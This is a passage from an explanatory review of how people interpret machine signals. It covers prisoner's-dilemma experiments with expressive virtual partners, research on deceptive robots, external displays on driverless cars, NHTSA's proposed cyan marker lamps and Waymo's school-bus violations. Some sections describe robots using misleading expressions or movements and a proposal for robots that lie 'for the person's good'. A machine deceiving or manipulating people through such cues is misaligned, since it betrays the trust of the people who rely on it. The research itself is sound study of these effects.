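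Other experiments used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting in any single round but both do better if both cooperate. According to Terada and Takeuchi's summary, de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch had people play against two virtual characters that both used tit-for-tat, copying the person's last move. People cooperated more with the character whose expressions suggested a cooperative aim. In a separate negotiation experiment, people conceded more to an angry character than to a happy one.

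De Melo and Terada (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, had 945 people in the United States and Japan play 20 rounds of a game with a partner shown as a face on screen. Some were told that the partner was a person and others that it was a machine, but it was always a program that played tit-for-tat. Players' points became tickets for a $30 lottery. The cooperative face showed joy after both sides cooperated and regret after the program took advantage of the player. The competitive face swapped the two expressions. People cooperated in about 45% of rounds with the cooperative face, 38% with a neutral one and 29% with the competitive one.

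When the face appeared to come from the other country, people cooperated less with a supposed machine (34%) than with a supposed person (41%). This difference was no longer significant when the face showed cooperative expressions.

The face gave players no useful information about the program's next move, because both the expression and the move depended on the result of the last round, which the player had already seen. Two people who made the same choices would have met the same moves, whichever expressions they saw. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can interpret a machine's expression as they would a person's, even when nothing connects it to the machine's aims. It used faces on a screen, so a physical robot might have a stronger or weaker effect.

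### Whether people learn to discount such cues

The best evidence that people sometimes discount an expression comes from an experiment with 321 people. In *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, de Melo and Terada (2020) compared a generous program with an extortionate one, and told every player that their partner was another participant. Players scored 5 each if both cooperated and 3 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 7 and the other player 2.

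The generous program always cooperated after the person had cooperated, and sometimes did so after a defection. The extortionate program cooperated 69% of the time after both had cooperated and 54% of the time after taking advantage of the person, but never after the person had defected. These rules give the following average scores per round in a long game, with the person's score first:

| | Generous program | Extortionate program |
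|---|---|---|
| Person always cooperates | 5.0, 5.0 | 3.9, 5.7 |
| Person always defects | 4.2, 2.7 | 3.0, 3.0 |

People cooperated more with the generous program when it had the cooperative face. With the extortionate program, the face made no detectable difference, and people rated its cooperative expressions as less genuine. Compared with always defecting, always cooperating gains a person 0.9 points per round against the extortionate program and 0.8 against the generous one, so the face's lack of effect with the extortionate program cannot be explained by cooperation being pointless.

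The evidence that the face mattered more with the generous program is tentative. The standard test fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.068), although a more targeted test found a difference. People may also have seen fewer expressions to react to with the extortionate program, because mutual defection was probably more common with it and every face stayed neutral after mutual defection.

The influence of the face did not change detectably over the 20 rounds, though it should have faded if people were learning that the face did not predict the partner's next move. They seem instead to have discounted friendly expressions that clashed with the partner's behaviour. An uninformative expression that fits a robot's behaviour might therefore keep its influence longer.

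There is some evidence that people learn to discount a robot's misleading movements. *RoboLeaks* (Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier research, a robot that openly swerved towards a false target fooled people at first, but less once they had adapted. Subtler or changing movements kept people uncertain for longer. People who played games against deceptive robots also grew more suspicious, though early on they might not be able to tell honesty from deception. In the sorting task with iCub described earlier, people learned to ignore a gaze that was right only half the time, but that robot had nothing to gain from misleading them.

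Ignoring a cue may take effort. The Italian Institute of Technology describes an experiment in which 40 people played chicken against the robot iCub using simulated cars. They responded more slowly when the robot met their eyes while they were deciding. Agnieszka Wykowska, who led the research, told ScienceAlert that the brain needs "effortful and costly processes" to try to ignore such a gaze. Participants could not simply look away, because the experimenters had told them to look at the robot before each choice (Kompatsiari, 2022).

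None of these experiments directly tests whether people would stop trusting a physical robot's humanlike cue if the robot gained when they misread it and they had a chance to learn from the results. Nexi's partners and the students in the ultimatum game each played only once. A direct test could repeat Nexi's game over many rounds with three groups. The gestures would predict how many tokens the robot gives in the first group, nothing in the second, and the opposite of what they predict in people in the third. If people learned, the three groups would come to respond differently to the same gestures.

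### Signs that would give a deceptive robot away

Esposito and colleagues propose using the way people usually interpret behaviour to make a robot's deception easier to notice. They consider robots that deceive someone for that person's own good, for instance by playing down an injury to keep them calm during a rescue. When such a robot said something false, it would also show signs that look involuntary, as a nervous person might fidget or blink more. They outline a test in which students would play a problem-solving game with a robot, but report no data.

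Such a sign would be a signal made to look like an accidental cue, and people might not read it correctly. Esposito and colleagues cite research in which only a higher voice and wider pupils were particularly reliable signs of lying. Some other signs depend heavily on the situation. For example, liars seem to touch their faces less than other people, yet face-touching was one of the gestures that made Nexi seem less trustworthy. The findings do not contradict each other, because lying and keeping money are different behaviours, but an engineer could not assume that people would read a robot's face-touching as a sign of lying.

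If people did read the signs well, falsehoods meant to comfort them would no longer work. An operator who wanted to deceive people for profit would leave the signs out, and people who had learned to look for them might then trust that robot more because it showed none. The proposal therefore works only if the robot's operator and the person share an interest, or if a rule requires every operator to include the signs.

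Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* reports a study in which 498 people each read one of three stories about a deceptive robot. They disapproved most of a robot that hid a capacity or internal state, and less of one that gave the impression of a state it did not have. A smile with no feeling behind it is the second kind of deception, and the experiments with faces suggest that it can influence how people treat a machine. However, the participants were judging a story, and might have been less tolerant if a smiling robot had cost them money.

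## Automated vehicles on public roads

Driverless taxis already operate on ordinary streets, where people have to interpret vehicles that nobody has explained to them. To help, engineers have proposed many external human–machine interfaces (eHMIs), which are lights, text or symbols displayed on a vehicle for people outside it.

In *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026) asked whether a decade of this research has brought designers closer to agreement. They searched four databases in July 2025 and narrowed 2,400 records to 512 publications, then added 108 from the reference lists of earlier reviews, for a total of 620. One author classified all of them by hand. The team could not pool the results statistically, because studies used the same names for different measures and often did not report effect sizes. They also checked 47 companies for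 patents, prototypes and vehicles in service, and collected the applicable regulations and standards.

### From many designs to a few lamps

Lights appear in 163 of the publications and screens in 153, followed by faces or eyes (47), sounds (44) and images projected onto the road (37). Industry prototypes include an Audi laser designed to write "Stop!" for pedestrians, a Jaguar vehicle with virtual eyes, and a smiling car from the engineering firm Semcon.

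Vehicles in service mostly use plainer signals. Zoox uses coloured lights and familiar blinkers. Waymo put LED domes on its roofs in 2020 so that riders could find their car, and by 2023 the domes also showed a few symbols and warned cyclists when a door was about to open. Regulation further limits the choice of signals. National rules written for automated vehicles mainly concern a lamp that shows when the automated system is driving.

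Tran and colleagues describe the narrowing of designs as a filtering funnel. A good design may have been dropped because it was illegal or expensive, so the designs that remain are not necessarily the ones people read best. Lighting laws that predate driverless cars restrict the colour, position, brightness and flashing of vehicle lamps, and a UN regulation allows only white symbols in projections.

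The message has also changed. Researchers have converged on simple visual cues that show what the vehicle is about to do, while regulators have concentrated on signalling whether a person or the automated system is driving.

Reviewers largely agree that a display should describe what the vehicle is doing, not tell people what to do. Some pedestrians prefer instructions, but "walk" is bad advice for a second person who sees the same display while another car is approaching them. In Lewis's basic game, "I am stopping" and "walk" are equivalent signals, but when several people see the display, only the description is true for all of them.

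Few publications cover how displays fail. Tran and colleagues counted 14 on malfunctions, misleading signals or excessive trust, 13 on familiarity with displays, and 10 set in places where automated vehicles were already being used or tested on the road. The other publications offer little evidence of how often people would misread a display in traffic, or whether they would improve with practice.

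### What a display can add to braking

Pedestrians get most of their information from how a vehicle slows, stops or edges forward. Reviewers disagree about whether a display can add anything useful. According to Tran and colleagues, de Winter and Dodou collected the arguments on both sides. Critics hold that pedestrians need no information beyond the vehicle's movement, and that displays compete for their limited attention and may encourage over-reliance. Supporters reply that a display can correct a misjudgement of the car's movement, substitute for eye contact, and convey facts that movement cannot, such as whether the car is automated.

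Both sides could be right about different moments of the same encounter. Suppose half of the approaching cars will yield and all of these slow down early, while one in ten of the others also slows early for other reasons. A pedestrian who sees a car begin to slow should be 91% sure that it will yield. A pedestrian who needs to be 95% sure before crossing will wait. If the car also has a yield light that people read correctly 90% of the time, seeing the light should make the pedestrian 99% sure, which is enough to cross. A few seconds later, the car is barely moving. If only one in a hundred of the cars that will not yield would be that slow by then, the movement alone should make the pedestrian 99% sure, and the light would not change the decision.

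In this example, the light mainly saves the pedestrian time. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, by Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), cites earlier research in which some pedestrians began looking at the windscreen when the car was about 25 metres away. A car travelling at 30 km/h that brakes evenly over 25 metres takes six seconds to stop, so a pedestrian who would otherwise wait for it to stop could save several seconds.

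In a Korean government project, projected messages cut the time pedestrians took to decide whether to cross by 3.64 seconds, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The summary also reports that everyone decided to cross when the message said the vehicle was yielding. But people who always cross when they see that message would also cross when it was wrong.

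### Virtual streets and hidden drivers

Experiments in virtual reality tend to clearly favour displays, while trials with physical vehicles give more mixed results. Tran and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how the studies measure outcomes. Laboratory studies often record reaction times and accuracy, whereas studies in real traffic often rely on people's ratings.

The headset set-up probably affects the results as well. Participants know that the experiment is about the cars, often meet only one at a time, and cannot be hurt. Sunlight never washes out the car's display. Small changes in speed may also be harder to judge in a headset than from a real kerb, which would make a light seem more useful.

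In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) tried to make the virtual street more realistic. Forty people each took three roles. They walked across a two-lane road, drove through a junction where every car had to give way to another, and cycled straight on while automated cars turned across their path. In each role they met automated cars with and without a light band. They did this with no distraction, with bystanders nearby, or with another road user crossing their path. The cyan band ran around all four sides of the car and pulsed slowly when the car was going to yield.

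With the band, people generally felt safer, trusted the cars more and found the task less mentally demanding. These benefits did not differ detectably between pedestrians, drivers and cyclists, and Colley and colleagues conclude that one design could serve all three. That is a reasonable working assumption, but an experiment with 40 people could miss a moderate difference.

The experiment also tested the band under favourable conditions. Colley and colleagues chose encounters in which the car yields, because a display should help most when a car has begun to slow and it is unclear whether it is giving way, being cautious or reacting to something uncertain. No car signalled that it would yield and then drove on, so the results do not show how people would cope with a false signal.

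Before there were many driverless cars on real streets, researchers studied how people would respond to them by hiding the driver. In a 2016 trial known as "Ghost Driver", Dirk Rothenbücher, Wendy Ju and colleagues disguised a driver as an empty car seat and recorded how 67 people responded at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. People reported seeing no driver, but most encounters went smoothly, except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as someone was about to cross. Tran and colleagues conclude from early trials of this kind that the cues people take from a car's movement largely carry over to automated vehicles.

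These trials are good evidence that an empty seat alone does not stop people from crossing. They are weaker evidence about automated driving, because a human still decided when to brake. Software that braked later or more abruptly might be harder for pedestrians to interpret. The trials also do not rule out that a display would have made the encounters quicker.

### A lamp code set by regulators

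People can understand a driverless car's braking from experience with other cars, but they have to learn what a new lamp means. Regulators can make this easier by setting one code for all manufacturers. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had already said it intended to update its vehicle lighting standard. On 23 October 2026, it announced a draft rule that would permit cyan lamps on automated vehicles.

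PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Tweaks Rules So Robo-Cars Can Skip Driver-Side Labels* (2026) lists NHTSA's notice as Federal Register document 2026-21794, "Modernization of FMVSS No. 108 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles". FMVSS No. 108 is the lighting standard, and ADS stands for automated driving system. The notice appeared on 26 October, and the public had until 25 November to comment.

A lit lamp would mean that the automated system is driving and that nobody in the vehicle is expected to watch the road. Potter reports in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that the lamps would have to shine steadily, switch on and off together, and go out as soon as a person is expected to monitor the driving. Each vehicle would carry four to eight lamps, spread over its front, back and both sides, all at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground. The rule would also cover autonomous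 trucks, as Garner-Bunch (2026) reports in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*.

The lamps would be optional for manufacturers. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren’t Expected to Monitor* (2026), NHTSA has not estimated their safety benefit and considers the available information insufficient to require them.

The choice of cyan is close to a convention in Lewis's sense, since another colour that vehicles do not already use could probably have done the same job. Mercedes-Benz says that turquoise did better than other colours in studies with test subjects, but a choice can have a slight advantage and still be a convention. Driving on the right is a convention even though the position of the steering wheel favours it. NHTSA's draft draws on a voluntary standard, SAE International's *Automated Driving System (ADS)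 Marker Lamp* (2025), which was first issued in 2019. A regulator can set the lamp's meaning for every manufacturer at once, but passers-by still have to learn it.

Mercedes-Benz tested turquoise lamps in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025 on cars with Drive Pilot, a system that drives the car under certain conditions but still needs a person who can take over. Someone is therefore still in the driver's seat when the lamps are lit, but the lamps may mean that this person is allowed to look away. In Germany, Drive Pilot works at up to 95 km/h in the right-hand lane of the motorway, where mostly other drivers and the police would see the lamps.

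In China, Tran and colleagues found a draft national standard for such lamps that was not yet in force. Two large operators there, Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai, rely mainly on the vehicle's movement to communicate. Tran and colleagues found no public record of either company using external displays widely, though a company could do so without publicising it.

Officials working on United Nations vehicle rules have not settled the details. A draft regulation summarised by GlobalAutoRegs applies only to vehicles that have the lamps, and would tentatively let countries prohibit them. At a meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems Marker Lamp* (2025), experts from France and Japan supported lamps that all road users, including pedestrians, could see from every direction. A later proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), would make the side lamps optional. It would also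 let a lamp share space with a turn signal and go dark while the signal flashes, whereas NHTSA would have all the lamps switch on and off together. A single dark lamp could then mean different things in different countries.

### What an unlit car tells a pedestrian

Under the US draft, an unlit car might have a human driver, an automated system that a person must supervise, or a driverless system whose maker chose not to fit the lamps. This is another case of the unknown repertoire problem, because people cannot tell whether a sender has nothing to report or lacks the signal.

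Suppose a share *d* of the cars on a street are driving themselves without supervision, and a share *f* of those have lamps that always work. The probability that an unlit car is driverless is then

*d*(1 − *f*) / (1 − *df*).

| Share of driverless cars with lamps | If 10% of all cars are driverless | If 50% are | If 90% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 47% | 89% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 1% | 9% | 47% |
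| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In every row of the table, a lit lamp identifies a driverless car. The absence of a lit lamp reliably indicates a human driver only when driverless cars are rare, in which case people would have guessed that anyway, or when nearly every driverless car has lamps. On a street where nine in ten cars are driverless, an unlit car is about as likely to be driverless as to have a human driver, even if 90% of the driverless cars have lamps. Making the lamps compulsory would solve this, but would require equipment whose benefit nobody has measured.

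Pedestrians cannot tell from a lit lamp whether a car will stop, because the lamp looks the same on a car that is about to yield and on one that has not detected them. It can still affect their decision if automated cars yield more often than human drivers do. Suppose automated cars yield 99% of the time and human drivers 80%, half of all cars are automated, and half of those have lamps. A lit car then yields 99% of the time and an unlit one 86%. A pedestrian who needs to be 95% sure that a car will yield crosses in front of lit cars and waits for unlit ones to pass.

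In the crossing game, this gave operators a reason to conceal that a car was automated, and an optional rule would let them do so. This is only a prediction, and Mercedes-Benz did the opposite by seeking permission to show its lamps. But companies have considered how people might treat cautious cars. One General Motors patent in the review describes a vehicle that would respond to hostile behaviour first by issuing warnings, then by changing its route or notifying the authorities.

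Pedestrians could also confuse the lamp with a yield light of the same colour. Colley and colleagues chose cyan for their pulsing band because earlier studies had found that it conveyed yielding well. Someone who had learned that cyan means yielding might step in front of a car whose steady cyan lamps meant only that software was driving. NHTSA's draft reduces the risk by forbidding flashing and extra cyan lights, which would rule out a band like the one in the experiment, but it cannot stop people from guessing that a special light on an approaching car means the car has seen them.

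### Vehicles that have to read people

Some signals that people give to vehicles are legally binding. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. The signal is standardised and mechanical, so it should be among the easier ones for software to recognise.

In September 2025 a Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove around a school bus that was letting children off with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo said the bus had partly blocked a driveway the taxi was leaving, and that the taxi could not see the lights or the stop arm from there. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported at least 19 cases that autumn in which Waymo cars illegally passed its buses, some of them after the company updated its software. In December Waymo issued a software recall covering about 3,000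 vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own inquiry in January 2026.

If Waymo's explanation of the Atlanta case is correct, the car failed to detect the signal rather than misinterpreting it. From the car's angle, a bus with its stop arm out looked much like a bus with the arm folded in, so not seeing a signal was weak evidence that it was safe to pass. Passing wrongly is also far worse than waiting needlessly. If it is 999 times as bad, the car should pass only when the estimated probability that passing is safe is at least 99.9%.

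The number of cases in Austin does not give an error rate, because it leaves out the times Waymo's cars stopped correctly for a bus. But violations after an update show that the update did not fully fix the problem.

A police officer's signals are harder for software to interpret than a stop arm. The software has to establish what the movement means, which vehicle it is meant for, and who is making it, since a wave can overrule a red light if it comes from an officer but not if it comes from a bystander. Tran and colleagues counted only three publications on groups such as construction workers and first responders, and six on gestures or requests that people direct at vehicles. However, they searched for work on external displays, so they would have missed much of the research on recognising gestures.

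Vehicles can predict what many pedestrians will do without interpreting gestures at all. Sun and colleagues start from the time *T* that the car needs to reach the point where the two paths cross. If the pedestrian is a distance *d* from that point and walking at speed *v*, the acceleration they would need to arrive at the same moment as the car is

*a* = 2(*d* − *vT*) / *T*².

Suppose a car will reach the crossing point in 3 seconds and a pedestrian is walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second. From 6 metres away, the pedestrian would have to accelerate by 0.4 metres per second every second to get there at the same time as the car, so they will probably let it go first. From 3 metres away, they would have to slow down to get there at the same time, so they will probably cross ahead of it.

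Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on the numerator and denominator of this fraction, using 275 encounters that drones had filmed at junctions without traffic lights. It correctly predicted in 95% of cases whether the pedestrian would go first. The published error figures would fit a test of 82 cases in which the classifier wrongly predicted twice that the pedestrian would go first and twice that they wouldn't. With four mistakes in 82 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 12%.

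The car makes the same calculation for itself and combines the two predictions. If the pedestrian seems ready to go and the car is ready to yield, it can leave its display off. If each seems to be waiting for the other, a display could break the deadlock. In a virtual-reality experiment, this selective display made crossing more efficient and distracted people less than a display that always came on at a fixed distance. The evidence has the usual weaknesses of virtual reality, but the idea fits the earlier calculation, in which a light was useful only while the car's movement was ambiguous.

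The formula uses only distance, speed and time, so it gives the same result for a pedestrian who stands at the kerb with a hand up to stop the car as for one who is waiting there for it to pass. To respond to the hand, the car would need a separate system for reading gestures and a rule for cases where a person's gesture and movement conflict.

### What researchers can learn by watching traffic

Observing people on the road can reveal habits that no designer planned. Tran and colleagues cite studies of people honking at and harassing automated vehicles. If NHTSA adopts its rule, observers could also record whether people step out sooner in front of cars with cyan lamps.

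Such a difference would not by itself show that people had learned the code. The companies that fit lamps might also program their cars to brake earlier, or operate in districts where residents are used to driverless taxis. Under an optional rule, a company could separate these explanations by fitting lamps to a randomly chosen half of an otherwise identical fleet.

Lewis's definition of a convention requires more than a regularity in behaviour. It also concerns what people expect of one another and whether they would have followed a different code if others had. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a car with its lamp lit may be relying on the lamp, on the car's braking, or on another pedestrian who has already started to cross. Interviews at the kerb could help to distinguish these cases, although people may not know which cue they used.

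Official records also capture dangerous misreadings much better than overcautious ones. A pedestrian who steps in front of a car that does not stop may appear in a crash report, and a car that ignores a stop arm may appear on the bus's camera. Someone who waits for a car that would have let them cross leaves no such record, so researchers would have to find those delays in ordinary street video.
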